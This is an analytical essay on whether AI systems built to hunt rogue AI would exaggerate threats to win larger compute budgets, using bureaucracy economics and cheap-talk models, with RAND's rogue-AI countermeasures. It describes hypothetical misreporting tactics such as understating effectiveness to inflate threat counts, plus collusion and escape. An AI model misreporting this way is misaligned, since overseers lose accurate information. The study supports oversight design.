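# Threat inflation by AI enforcers seeking larger compute budgets

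## What an AI enforcer is and why its threat reports are hard to check

An AI enforcer is an AI system whose job is to detect, track and stop rogue AI, meaning AI systems that act outside the control of the people responsible for them. AI enforcers are still mostly proposals. An enforcer would need compute, the processing capacity on which AI systems run, and a human institution, the budget-holder, would have to decide how much to supply. The budget-holder would depend heavily on the enforcer's own reports to judge how serious the threat is. If the enforcer gains from a larger budget, it has a reason to overstate the threat. Governments have long had the same problem with the armed services and intelligence agencies they fund. A well-known case is the "missile gap" that American estimates showed in the late 1950s.

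### Proposals for AI that polices AI

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) proposed an "AI Leviathan", a group of AI systems that would band together against selfish ones, and acknowledged that such a group might collude against humans. A year later, *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, described an "AI police force" in which "watchdogs" keep AI "workers" in check. A watchdog would be rewarded for showing convincingly that another system had attempted something unacceptable, and punished for an invalid or unjustified report. Because the reward depends on persuading a judge, the scheme works only as well as the judge can tell sound reports from merely convincing ones.

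Other proposals start from defense against attack. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) called on the United States to build a "digital immune system" of AI models that learn what normal activity looks like, flag departures from it and act to contain them before any human notices. Banks already use a simple version, anomaly-detection models that flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds, and email providers use similar tools against phishing. Nouri wants public research money to extend the approach to power grids, DNA synthesis and disinformation. Most of the dangers he lists come from people misusing AI. The ALIGN Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *AI Immune System (AIS)* is closer to an enforcer in the strict sense, because it would use AI to detect and neutralize "deviant AI agents" in real time. The argument for it is that one such agent could spread across hundreds of systems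 in seconds, too fast for human judgment to stop it.

*Could a company overpower nations*, a post by Ajeya Cotra on the blog Planned Obsolescence, gives the general reason to expect AI enforcers. People will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already rely on AI to find and patch vulnerabilities as fast as other AI can discover them. Cotra calls this dependence precarious. Developers are likely to train the defending systems in broadly similar ways, so the systems may share faults and even cooperate against the people they protect. And if one company pulls far ahead, its model may be the only one strong enough to guard against that same model. A budget-holder would then have no second system good enough to check the first one's reports.

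The fullest assessment of enforcers as a weapon of last resort is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by RAND, an American research organization. Vermeer asked what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, about a rogue AI that had spread around the world and posed an imminent catastrophic risk. He compared three options: detonating nuclear weapons in space, which would damage electronics on the ground through an electromagnetic pulse; shutting down the global internet; and releasing specialized AI tools, of which he considered two, against the rogue system.

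"Digital vermin" would be self-replicating programs that compete with the rogue AI for computing resources wherever it goes. They would work much like malware that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency, except that they would run useless calculations solely to keep computing power from the rogue AI. They would need advanced hacking abilities and the ability to modify themselves quickly enough to keep competing. Ideally they would also have a kill switch, though Vermeer notes that the rogue AI might discover and use it.

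"Hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI on infected machines and remove it. It would need the same hacking abilities as the rogue AI, enough strength to beat an adaptable opponent, and either human control or effective alignment with human interests. Vermeer suspects that strength and control may be incompatible, because a restrained hunter might lose to an unrestrained opponent.

Compute might close the gap. A rogue AI would probably have to steal its processing capacity from scattered devices, fighting their defenses as it went, while a hunter could have whole data centers set aside for it. Vermeer thinks this advantage might be enough to make up for the restraints, on the assumption that an AI system's capability really does depend on the compute available to it. The point matters a good deal for anyone setting the budget. If he is right, compute is what would let people keep a hunter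 under control and still have it win, so a request for more of it can be perfectly sincere. (Digital vermin raise the budget question less, since they would live on whatever capacity they seized.)

The AI tools look more likely to work than Vermeer's other two options. He roughly estimates that covering a tenth of the Earth's land with a strong enough pulse would take about 150 nuclear detonations, and an internet shutdown would at best contain the rogue AI without destroying it. But he calls the AI tools "highly speculative" and warns that they could escape control or have weaknesses that the rogue AI exploits. He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. His scenario is an extreme case, and an enforcer in regular service would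 presumably spend most of its time on smaller incidents and have to justify its compute year after year.

### Threat inflation, honest error and caution

The term "threat inflation" comes from the study of foreign policy. In *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear*, Thrall and Cramer (2009) defined it as an attempt by elites to create concern about a threat "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". They admitted that many scholars, including some of their own contributors, find the definition imperfect. Applied to an AI enforcer, the term means presenting a threat as greater or more urgent than a disinterested observer with the same evidence would.

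The phrase "with the same evidence" separates inflation from honest error. Suppose a faulty detector shows a hundred rogue systems when there are ten. A disinterested observer reading that detector would also report a hundred, so an enforcer that does the same is mistaken but isn't inflating the threat.

An enforcer can inflate a threat without lying. *Alarums and Excursions*, Benjamin Friedman's Cato Institute chapter on American defense politics, describes a common method of doing this, which is to mention a danger but not its probability. Someone could warn a beginner on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches, citing skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies, without saying anything false. Similarly, an enforcer could report that a rogue system "could copy itself to ten thousand servers" without saying how likely that is. Friedman adds that prudent warning is hard to tell from inflation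 when the speaker's job is to warn, and warning is a large part of an enforcer's job.

Deliberate caution is harder to separate out than error, because a cautious analyst also leans toward the high end. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, a study of how the Bush administration argued for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, offers four signs that distinguish inflation from what he calls "ordinary conservatism":

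- claims beyond anything disinterested experts would find plausible;
- worst-case answers to a whole range of questions that have little to do with one another;
- a double standard for evidence, which favors whatever supports the worst case;
- circular reasoning.

His example of circular reasoning is that officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons of mass destruction, and cited the supposed weapons as evidence of his intentions. An enforcer could similarly argue that a lack of traces proves rogue systems are good at hiding, and that their skill at hiding proves how dangerous they are. A budget-holder could spot that circular argument, or a series of unrelated worst cases, just by reading the reports. But somebody has to see the underlying evidence to judge whether a claim is plausible or whether the enforcer set aside contrary evidence.

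Scholars also disagree about why inflation happens, and Thrall and Cramer sort the explanations into four families. Realists attribute it to uncertainty, because leaders who cannot know an adversary's intentions plan for the worst, and may do so in good faith. Psychological explanations cite bias, including bias that lets people serve their own interests while sincerely believing that they do not. Domestic political explanations emphasize electoral, bureaucratic and material incentives, while constructivists emphasize national identity and culture. The first three have plausible counterparts in an AI enforcer, which may have thin evidence, a habit of over-warning learned in training, or the prospect of more compute. Better detectors help with thin evidence and retraining might help with the habit, but neither does much about the incentive. Outsiders also cannot tell from an overestimate which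 of these causes produced it.

### Why the budget-holder cannot simply look

The enforcer's private information is what it knows about the threat that the budget-holder cannot readily check. The enforcer has much of this information because it runs the sensors. Nouri's defensive models, for example, would operate inside the control systems of power stations and the production lines of DNA laboratories, where no official is watching. Military intelligence is similarly hard to check. According to the Cato Institute chapter, few organizations can afford the surveillance needed to locate foreign missiles, so information about such threats comes mostly from the government or from analysts tied to it.

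The volume of material also makes threat reports hard to check. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents through automatic violation detectors, sanctions and permanent logs, warns that capable agents could produce so much misdirection that human oversight becomes "informationally outmatched". Permanent logs help only if somebody can read them, and an enforcer might handle thousands of incidents. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), outside investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises examining a single incident, the 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They wrote an account of more than 90 pages and gave the company redaction rights.

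Some of the evidence also has to stay secret. A rogue system could learn from a published detection method what to avoid, much as knowing about a kill switch would help it disable digital vermin. The raw data may also include confidential records of the companies and utilities the enforcer protects. A budget-holder would probably see only a summary written by the enforcer.

Software threats are hard to assess, even for an analyst with no stake in the answer. Lin, in *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace* (2012), compares them with tanks. An analyst who has never seen a foreign tank still knows that it won't cross rough ground at 100 miles an hour, because tanks are broadly alike. Nobody can make such an estimate about a hostile program without inspecting its code. The Slammer worm of 2003 infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, even though a defect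 in its random number generator slowed it down. Analysts could tell that the worm might have been much worse only by inspecting its code.

Counting rogue AIs is not much help in judging a threat, because they are software and can copy themselves easily. A report of ten thousand copies might describe ten thousand dangers or a single danger with many idle duplicates. Finding out who is behind an attack is also difficult. In an exercise from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants playing senior American security officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and attribution was one of their main analytical needs.

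Lin mainly worries about how analysts estimate threats when evidence is this thin. They tend to assume that an attacker has every possible weapon and makes no mistakes, while the defender is only of average competence. These assumptions make the attacker appear stronger even when the two sides are evenly matched. Policymakers also tend to find very uncertain assessments useless, which gives analysts a reason to understate their uncertainty. All of this can happen even if nobody wants a bigger budget. Lin does not conclude that the danger is small, because he thinks worst-case assessments of an adversary's intent may turn out to be accurate. A budget-holder who dismissed every alarming report would therefore sometimes dismiss an accurate one.

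### Three conditions for the problem

An enforcer will inflate a threat to win compute only if it has private information about the threat, it gains from a larger budget, and that budget rises with the threat it reports. Removing any one of these conditions weakens the problem, though each remedy has limits.

An AI enforcer has less private information when someone else can see the same evidence and has a reason to disclose it. In Friedman's example, an army exaggerates an enemy's strength to win money for more soldiers, and an air force corrects the record because the money might come out of its own budget. Two AI enforcers competing for a fixed pool of compute might check each other in the same way. If the pool could grow, both would gain by overstating the threat they share. Cotra's point about similarly trained systems also suggests that they might not behave as rivals at all.

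An enforcer with nothing to gain from extra compute would still make mistakes, and thin evidence might still push its estimates upward, but it would have no reason to inflate them for the sake of its budget. An enforcer that values its compute could have a stronger incentive to exaggerate once it has removed most rogue AI. Friedman observes that interests built around a threat outlive it and may even promote it harder as it fades, because they are then in danger themselves.

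The simplest remedy to describe is to stop basing an enforcer's compute budget on its threat reports. If the budget is fixed, exaggeration brings no extra compute. But a fixed budget may leave the enforcer too weak when the threat really does grow, and according to Vermeer, compute could be the enforcer's main advantage.

There appears to be no documented case of an AI enforcer inflating a threat to obtain compute. That is weak evidence that the problem would not arise, because it has had few opportunities to occur. Hunter/killer AI and digital vermin exist only as concepts. The fraud and phishing filters Nouri describes flag individual events, but they do not report the size of the overall danger to a funder or request more capacity to meet it. For now, the expectation that an enforcer might exaggerate is an inference from how human agencies behave and from the incentives such a system would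 face.

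## Working out what an enforcer gains by exaggerating

Economists and political scientists have modeled budget-seeking agencies since the 1960s, and their models can be used to estimate how much an AI enforcer could gain by overstating a threat. The economist William Niskanen introduced the best-known model in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), where he asked how large a government bureau would grow if its head sought only the largest possible budget. He developed the answer further in his 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*.

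### Niskanen's budget maximizer

Niskanen argued that an official's salary, reputation, power and patronage all rise with the bureau's budget. Even officials who care little for money and want to make changes in the public interest need funds to do it, so he thought budget maximization was a fair approximation of their behavior too. Whether it fits an AI system is an open question, but this section assumes for now that it does.

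In the model, the bureau is the only supplier of its service. It knows how much the budget-holder would pay for any given amount, but the budget-holder does not know the bureau's costs. The bureau offers a year's output for a year's budget instead of selling by the unit, and the budget-holder can take the package or go without. The only limit on the bureau is that the budget has to cover its costs.

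Suppose an enforcer patrols computer networks for rogue AI, and Q units of patrol are worth 100Q − 0.5Q² to the budget-holder (in thousands of dollars, say). Each unit costs 60, mostly for compute. The first unit is worth about 100 and each further unit about 1 less than the one before, as would happen if the enforcer searched the most likely hiding places first.

A well-informed budget-holder would buy units until the next one was worth only what it cost. That happens at 40 units, where the next unit is worth 100 − 40 = 60, equal to its cost. The budget is then 2,400 and the patrols are worth 3,200, so the budget-holder gains 800.

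A budget maximizer instead looks for the largest package that the budget-holder would accept rather than have no patrols. The budget-holder will pay up to 100Q − 0.5Q², and the patrols cost 60Q. Both amounts equal 4,800 at 80 units, so the enforcer offers 80 units for 4,800, which leaves the budget-holder with no net benefit. Each unit after the 40th costs more than it is worth, and the losses on these units cancel out the budget-holder's gain on the first 40.

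An efficiency review would not catch this enforcer's overproduction. As Niskanen points out, a bureau in this position has no "fat", because it needs its whole budget to produce the output it promised. If the cost per unit is constant, that output is double the efficient amount. If the cost per unit rises with output, the excess is smaller. In Niskanen's numerical example, a bureau produces about 167 units where a competitive industry would produce 100.

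Waste does appear if patrols become cheap enough. If the unit cost fell from 60 to 40, the budget-holder would pay more than cost for any package up to 120 units. But the enforcer has no reason to go past 100, because the 101st unit is worth nothing to the budget-holder and would add nothing to the budget. It stops at 100 units and asks for 5,000, although the patrols cost only 4,000. Niskanen expected a bureau in this position to have no interest in finding out or revealing its lowest possible costs. In a human agency the surplus might pay for unnecessary staff. In an AI enforcer it could be idle compute, a fifth of the total. Since the price of computing tends to fall, a budget-holder should expect this case to come up.

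*An Adaptive Model of Bureaucratic Politics* (Bendor and Moe, 1985) lists the advantages that Niskanen gives his bureau: a near monopoly of information about costs, perfect knowledge of what the legislature will pay, the power to make take-it-or-leave-it proposals, and often the help of legislative committees that want more of the service than their colleagues do. An AI enforcer might lack some of these. Compute has a market price, for example, so a budget-holder could check what a given quantity should cost, though not how much a patrol needs. But the enforcer would also have an advantage that Niskanen's basic model leaves out. The model assumes that the budget-holder already knows what the service is worth, whereas an AI enforcer's budget-holder would learn much of that from the enforcer.

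### Overstating the need instead of the cost

Threat inflation overstates how much the budget-holder needs the patrols. Suppose the enforcer can no longer make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the budget-holder chooses the quantity at the true price of 60. The enforcer can then influence that choice only through its threat report. The 100 in the value formula represents the seriousness of the threat, since patrols are worth more when there is more for them to stop. Now suppose the enforcer reports 120 instead.

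The budget-holder buys until 120 − Q = 60, which gives 60 units and a budget of 3,600. A 20 percent exaggeration has raised the budget by 50 percent. The patrols are really worth 4,200, so the true net benefit falls from 800 to 600. By the inflated figures, however, the patrols are worth 5,400, for an apparent net benefit of 1,800. A cost-benefit reviewer who accepted the threat report would conclude that the larger budget was better value than the smaller one.

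| What the enforcer does | Units of patrol | Budget | True net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the need honestly | 40 | 2,400 | 800 |
| Overstates the need by 10% | 50 | 3,000 | 750 |
| Overstates the need by 20% | 60 | 3,600 | 600 |
| Overstates the need by 40% | 80 | 4,800 | 0 |
| Reports honestly but makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer | 80 | 4,800 | 0 |

By exaggerating the threat by 40 percent, the enforcer gets exactly what Niskanen's bureau gets, even though it can't dictate terms. A budget-holder could therefore control the quantity, know the unit cost, and still lose its entire net benefit by believing the threat report.

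The budget grows faster than the exaggeration because purchases depend on the gap between what the first patrols are worth and what they cost. With an honest report, that gap is 40. Adding 20 to the reported need, a 20 percent exaggeration, widens the gap to 60, so purchases rise by half. An enforcer gains most from exaggerating when its patrols are expensive and barely worth buying. If each unit cost 80, the same exaggeration would double the budget, from 1,600 to 3,200. At a unit cost of 20, it would add only a quarter.

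The enforcer's gain and the budget-holder's loss also grow at different rates. Each extra 10 percent of exaggeration brings the enforcer another 600. The budget-holder loses 50 at 10 percent exaggeration, 200 at 20 percent and 800 at 40 percent, since doubling the exaggeration quadruples the loss. Slight exaggeration therefore does the budget-holder little harm while benefiting the enforcer quite a lot, so it is the kind most likely to go on unnoticed. For the same reason, a budget-holder with limited time should worry mainly about large exaggerations.

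The budget-holder does much worse if the enforcer can both inflate the threat and make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. With an honest report, such an offer can at worst reduce the budget-holder's net benefit to zero, because the budget-holder would refuse anything worse. But if an inflated report convinces the budget-holder that the need is 120, it will accept 120 units for 7,200. Under the true formula no amount of patrol is worth more than 5,000, so the budget-holder would have been better off with no enforcer.

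Niskanen expected bureaus to try to increase the demand for their services, and officials to spend a good part of their time on promotion. One form of promotion he described is citing a public "need" or a military "requirement" that has to be met whatever the cost. Such a claim makes the first units look vital without necessarily making the last ones look more useful. Suppose the enforcer persuades the budget-holder that the first unit of patrol is worth 200 and that the value then falls steeply, reaching 60 at the fortieth unit as before. A budget-holder that buys at a unit price still stops at 40. But one facing a take-it-or-leave-it offer would now pay about 5,700 for 57 units, whereas before being persuaded it would have paid 4,800 for 80. Claims of vital requirements are most dangerous when the budget-holder can't buy less than the full package.

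An enforcer could come to exaggerate by trial and error, without ever comparing what it would gain from honest and exaggerated reports. Bendor and Moe built a computer simulation of an agency that knows very little and learns this way. If it changed its behavior in the last period and ended up better off, it moves further in the same direction; if it ended up worse off, it reverses. The simulated agency adjusts its efficiency, not its threat reports, but the same rule would have a similar effect on reports. An enforcer that happened to sound slightly more alarmed one year, and got more compute, would sound more alarmed the next. Over time, it could end up inflating the threat by a wide margin.

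### Budget-holders who bargain

Niskanen's critics objected mainly to how passive the legislature is in his model. Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, observed that it reveals the most it would pay for every level of service and then lets the bureau choose the level. They thought this was irrational, and also unrealistic because legislatures make the final budget decisions.

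Miller and Moe kept most of Niskanen's assumptions but let a legislative committee choose the quantity at a flat price per unit. They thought real committees often did something similar. In a dispute over which aircraft should give close support to ground troops, for example, each candidate had a price ($4.6 million for the Harrier), and the committee seemed able to order any number it wanted. The bureau could still lie about its costs, but quoting a higher price now meant a smaller order.

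As the patrol example shows, a flat unit price largely removes the reward for overstating costs but leaves the reward for overstating the threat intact. If a unit costs 60 and the enforcer claims 70, the budget-holder buys 30 units and the budget falls from 2,400 to 2,100, so the enforcer does best by being honest about cost. If a unit really costs 40, the enforcer would claim 50, sell 50 units and collect 2,500, compared with 2,400 if it told the truth. Exaggerating the cost by 25 percent would therefore raise its budget by only 4 percent. If it instead told the truth about cost and exaggerated the need by 25 percent, its budget would rise by 42 percent, to 3,400.

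The committee could protect itself further by hiding how much it was willing to pay, which Miller and Moe call "demand-concealing" oversight. The bureau has to go first, stating how much it would supply at each price. Since it doesn't know what the committee wants, it can't tell whether a given lie would raise or lower its budget, so it does best by revealing its true average cost. The committee then buys the efficient amount. Miller and Moe warned against some popular budget reforms because a legislature that spells out its goals and priorities in detail shows the bureau how much it could charge.

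Concealment would do less against an AI enforcer that inflates the threat. Miller and Moe's committee knows what the service is worth to it and keeps that to itself, but an AI enforcer's budget-holder depends on the enforcer to tell it what patrols are worth. The budget-holder could hide how much it would spend to avert a given amount of damage, and then the enforcer would not know how much a particular exaggeration would add to its budget. But the enforcer would still know to overstate the threat, because a higher reported threat, if believed, can only increase the budget, whereas a higher claimed cost may shrink it.

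Who sits on the overseeing committee also matters. Niskanen suggested that legislators who want a lot of a service tend to end up on the committee that oversees it, and then present the full legislature with a package it can only accept or reject. Miller and Moe modeled this case by dividing the legislature into three equal groups that pay equal taxes but value the service differently, and giving the most enthusiastic group control of the committee. When that group's enthusiasm is extreme and the middle group is typical of the legislature, Niskanen's result holds again in full, even if the committee conceals its demand. Here the committee holds the take-it-or-leave-it power and uses it on the bureau's behalf. Even a well-meaning government might reproduce this arrangement if it appointed only the people most worried about rogue AI to oversee its enforcer.

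The same model can also produce budgets that are too small. If one group gets nearly all the benefit and the other two are nearly indifferent, the middle group will block spending that would be worthwhile for society. Miller and Moe concluded that some parts of government are probably too large while others are "systematically underfunded". An AI enforcer could be overfunded or underfunded. Companies and utilities that had already been attacked might value it highly, while everyone else might see little reason to pay for it until they were attacked too.

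### Alternatives to the take-it-or-leave-it offer, and rival enforcers

Conybeare (1984), in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, pointed out that Niskanen's result depends on perfect price discrimination. A take-it-or-leave-it offer lets the bureau in effect charge the highest acceptable price for each unit, such as 100 for the first and 99 for the second. Conybeare thought this gave the bureau an implausible degree of power. Without price discrimination, a budget-maximizing bureau may produce no more than a competitive industry would, and sometimes less.

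The power of a take-it-or-leave-it offer also depends on what happens if the budget-holder refuses. Conybeare cites work by Romer and Rosenthal on agencies that put their spending proposals directly to voters, with a fixed fallback budget if the voters refuse. They found that the agencies spent more than the competitive level, particularly when the fallback was below what the typical voter wanted. In the patrol example the fallback is zero, which is why the enforcer can get 80 units. If refusal meant 20 units for 1,200, the budget-holder would gain 600 by refusing, and the largest package it would accept is 60 units. If refusal meant the efficient 40 units, the enforcer could get no more than 40. A budget-holder can therefore take away most of this power by deciding in advance what the enforcer receives if they fail to agree. The fallback has to rest on an honest estimate, though, because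 one based on last year's inflated report would preserve the exaggeration.

The evidence on human agencies gives little support to the idea that bureaus maximize their budgets. A bureau that wanted the largest budget would stop expanding its output once further output began to reduce its total budget. Conybeare reports a survey by McGuire of three studies with 19 relevant estimates. The bureau had stopped short of that point in only 6 of them and had gone past it in the rest. Conybeare attributes this to the bureaus having less bargaining power than Niskanen supposed, and to sponsors pushing them to produce more for the money. But most of the studies dealt with local governments, whose sponsors may know more about the service and be more involved in budget decisions than national legislatures. A town council, for example, can see whether the streets are clean. An AI enforcer's budget-holder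 would know far less about the enforcer's service, so these findings are only modestly reassuring.

Niskanen's preferred remedy was competition. He wanted legislatures to encourage new bureaus, let existing ones take over each other's work, and shift money to whichever performed best. Conybeare agreed that competition should generally reduce a bureau's power to dictate terms. He cites a study by Deacon of local governments in the Los Angeles area, which found lower spending where they bought services from outside than where their own departments produced them. He also describes a supporting test by Niskanen, which found that some bureaus got larger budgets after a merger than they would have had separately.

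Rival AI enforcers would probably keep each other's prices down, since if one charged 70 for a unit of patrol, another could offer it for 60. It is less clear that they would keep each other's threat reports honest. Conybeare notes that competing bureaus may spend resources on wasteful "political advertising", and may even collude. Rivals also share the gains from an overstated threat as long as total funding can grow. In the patrol example, two equal enforcers that both reported 120 would receive 1,800 each. If one of them convinced the budget-holder that the true figure was 100, the total would fall to 2,400, and that enforcer would need more than three-quarters of it to gain from being honest. A budget-holder that wants rivals to expose each other would have to reward them generously for doing so.

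Conybeare also argues that when a service benefits people who do not pay for it, the sponsor ignores their benefit and buys too little. Rogue AI can cross borders, so a nationally funded enforcer would also protect foreigners. If the first unit of patrol is worth 100 to the country that pays and another 20 to everyone else, an enforcer that reports a value of 120 gets the budget that would be best for the world as a whole. An inflated budget is therefore not always larger than it ought to be, although the enforcer has still misled its budget-holder, which is paying for benefits it never agreed to provide.

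### Which way would an enforcer misreport?

An enforcer may not always make its work look as valuable as possible, although the discussion so far has taken that for granted. *Bureaucratic Expertise versus Legislative Authority* (Bendor, Taylor and Van Gaalen, 1985) builds on the models of Niskanen and of Miller and Moe, but assumes that politicians have trouble observing what a bureau produces. Under "some plausible conditions", bureaus in its model overstate the costs of their programs and understate the benefits.

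An enforcer could understate the benefits of its work and still exaggerate the threat. The value of a patrol depends on how much danger exists and how much of it each unit of patrol removes. Playing down the danger would make patrols seem less valuable, but the enforcer could also do this by understating its own effectiveness while exaggerating the danger.

The patrol figures can illustrate how an enforcer could gain by understating its effectiveness, although this example is not Bendor and colleagues' own derivation. Suppose a unit of patrol costs 40, and the enforcer claims that it gives only four-fifths of the protection it really does. A full unit of protection now appears to cost 50. The budget-holder buys less protection but spends more in total, 2,500 instead of 2,400. If the true cost is 60, the same claim shrinks the budget. Whether the enforcer gains therefore depends on how sharply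 the budget-holder cuts back when protection looks expensive.

An AI enforcer could easily overstate the threat and understate its own effectiveness in a single claim. Suppose it has found ten rogue systems. Saying that its searches catch half of all rogue systems would imply that there are 20, while saying that they catch a tenth would imply that there are 100. Claiming the lower rate makes the threat five times as large and gives the budget-holder a reason to allocate more compute to searching. The claim also sounds candid because it admits weakness, so a budget-holder that looked only for boasting would miss the exaggeration.

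In the model by Bendor and colleagues, the politicians expect the bureau to act strategically and set up a monitoring system in response. Even imperfect monitoring reduces deception, whether or not the legislature conceals what it is willing to pay. That matters for an AI enforcer because concealment offers so little protection against an inflated threat. If the head of the bureau dislikes risk, the bureau also deceives less when the legislature's demand or the penalty for deception is harder to predict. This second finding is less likely to apply to an AI enforcer, which may not dislike risk or respond to penalties.

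### When the budget-holder expects exaggeration

A budget-holder that suspects exaggeration might discount every report. Suppose it assumes that the enforcer always overstates the need by 20 percent. When the enforcer reports 120, the budget-holder reads this as 100 and buys the efficient 40 units. But if an honest enforcer reports 100, the budget-holder reads this as about 83 and sets the budget at 1,400 instead of 2,400. The honest enforcer then has to exaggerate to get the right budget. A dishonest enforcer that noticed the discount would report 144, and the budget-holder would need a bigger discount.

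Crawford and Sobel worked out how this kind of contest ends in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the founding paper on what economists call "cheap talk". Talk is cheap in their sense when the speaker gives up nothing by saying it and the listener can't verify it. One party knows the facts and sends a message to the other, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The two parties want similar but not identical things, and each understands the other's motives.

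When the model is applied to an enforcer, the threat can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the budget-holder considers every level equally likely. The budget-holder wants funding to match the threat, so that a threat of 0.5 gets funding of 0.5. The enforcer always wants funding to be 0.1 higher than the threat. For each of them, the harm grows with the square of the gap between the actual funding and the funding it wants.

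Suppose first that the budget-holder believes exact figures. If the true threat is 0.5, the enforcer wants funding of 0.6, so it reports 0.6. The budget-holder knows about this bias and subtracts 0.1, so the enforcer reports 0.7, and so on. The budget-holder therefore can't rely on any exact figure, because the enforcer can always do slightly better by reporting slightly more.

Vague reports can stay honest even when the enforcer wants more funding than the threat warrants. Suppose the enforcer can send only two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and the budget-holder funds the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for the lower message and 0.65 for the higher one. An enforcer that sees a threat of 0.25 would like funding of 0.35. An honest report brings 0.2 too little and an exaggerated one brings 0.3 too much, so it prefers to tell the truth, because the only exaggeration available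 is larger than it wants. An enforcer that sees a threat of 0.35 would like 0.45, and the higher message, which is true, gets it closer to that than the lower one.

The dividing line has to be at 0.3. An enforcer that sees a threat of exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so it doesn't care which message it sends. With two messages and a bias of *b*, the line falls at 0.5 − 2*b*. A smaller bias allows more detail. With a bias of 0.1, the enforcer can credibly distinguish at most two levels of threat. With a bias of 0.05, it can distinguish three, with the lines at about 0.13 and 0.47. At a bias of 0.25, the line between two messages reaches zero and the lower message disappears. The enforcer's reports then carry no information, and the budget-holder does best to ignore them and fund 0.5 every time.

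In each of these cases, the budget-holder is right on average. After hearing "above 0.3" it provides 0.65, which is the average threat in that range. But it can't tell one serious threat from another. Threats of 0.35 and 0.95 produce the same message and get the same funding, so the milder one gets nearly twice what it needs and the graver one about two-thirds. The messages are also vaguest at the top of the scale, where the upper range is more than twice as wide as the lower one, so an enforcer that has found something terrible can't distinguish it from something fairly bad in its report.

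The enforcer also suffers from this. Its expected loss, measured by the squared mismatch, is about four times what it would be if it could commit to reporting exact figures truthfully. With that commitment, it would still get 0.1 less than it wanted every time, but its funding would follow the threat. So even an enforcer that wants extra compute could have a reason to welcome outside checks on its reports, if it also cares about matching resources to the danger.

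Niskanen's budget maximizer wants the largest budget whatever the threat, so it would always send the most alarming message, and a budget-holder who knew this would learn nothing from the message. Crawford and Sobel's assumption of limited bias is more hopeful. It describes an enforcer that takes its job seriously but values its own work somewhat more than its budget-holder does, as many human agencies probably do.

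Both versions assume that the budget-holder knows how strong the bias is. It can estimate the bias of an established human agency by comparing years of warnings with what later happened. A new AI enforcer would have no such history, so the budget-holder would have to guess. If it guessed 0.25 and the enforcer was honest, it would disregard an accurate report of a threat at 0.95 and provide about half the funding the threat required.

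## Judging whether a particular AI enforcer would want a larger budget

In Niskanen's model, a bureau grows because the official in charge gains pay, power and standing from a larger budget. Software has no use for most of these. An AI enforcer could still "want" a larger budget in the sense that it tends to act in ways that bring it more compute. Whether a particular enforcer does so depends on its design, training and funding.

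### How well the motive fits human officials

The assumption that officials want larger budgets is doubtful even for humans. In *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, the economist David Friedman compares two officials, Abe and Bernie. Abe has a budget of $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms, which leaves $100,000 for himself, his secretary and his office rent. Bernie has $1 million and no duties, and most people would rather be Bernie. Friedman concludes that officials want the surplus, which is the budget minus the lowest cost of the output they have promised.

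Niskanen had already reached much the same view. *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (Weimer, 2013), an obituary of Niskanen, reports that he revised his model in 1975 after a critique by Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger. In *A Reassessment*, Niskanen (1996) wrote that the budget-maximizing assumption should be dropped entirely, and replaced it with the assumption that officials maximize their "discretionary budget", which is the same thing as Friedman's surplus. Officials cannot legally pocket this money, so they spend it on extra staff and equipment, or on projects that please the politicians who oversee them. Niskanen changed his mind partly because of evidence that officials' salaries depend only weakly on the size or growth of their bureaus' budgets. He also suspected that his years as a defense analyst had misled him. Military officers can win promotion only within their own service,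 so they may gain more from its growth than civilians who can move elsewhere.

In the patrol example, a budget maximizer making a take-it-or-leave-it offer sold 80 units and had nothing left over. Under the revision, an enforcer that wanted surplus would instead offer the efficient 40 units and charge the full 3,200 they are worth, which is 800 more than they cost. If it also exaggerated the need by 20 percent, its surplus would rise to 1,800. But if the budget-holder pays only the true cost of each unit, there is no surplus whatever the quantity, so this enforcer gains nothing by exaggerating.

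Niskanen acknowledged that some officials are "zealots", a term he took from Anthony Downs. Zealots care about the bureau's output and will cut waste to produce more of it. Niskanen thought they usually don't get their way, because their colleagues and political overseers prefer to spend the surplus in other ways. An AI enforcer trained to catch rogue AI would probably be more like a zealot than like Bernie, and it might have no colleagues who want to use the surplus differently. Limiting its budget to the compute its patrols need would not restrain it, since it would want the patrols themselves.

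The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy began from the same economic models of bureaucracy but offered a different account in *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State* (1985). *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy* (Dollery and Hamburger, 1995) clearly summarizes his conclusions. An agency's "core budget" pays for its own operations, while its "program budget" also includes money it passes on to others. Senior officials benefit mostly from the core budget, but the program budget is the one that takes hard work to defend in public. Growth also benefits everyone in the agency, whether or not they fought for it, so each official has a reason to leave the fighting to someone else. Dunleavy therefore expected senior officials to put their effort into "bureau-shaping", which meant turning their agencies into small policy units close to power and handing the routine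 work to others.

Dunleavy's model still predicts budget maximization where the core budget makes up most of the total, as in agencies that deliver services or enforce regulations. An AI enforcer that spends nearly everything on running itself would belong in this group. It might also avoid the problem of each official leaving others to push for a larger budget, because copies of one model could all pursue the same objective. The comparison is limited, though, because Dunleavy's officials value the core budget for what it does for their own working lives.

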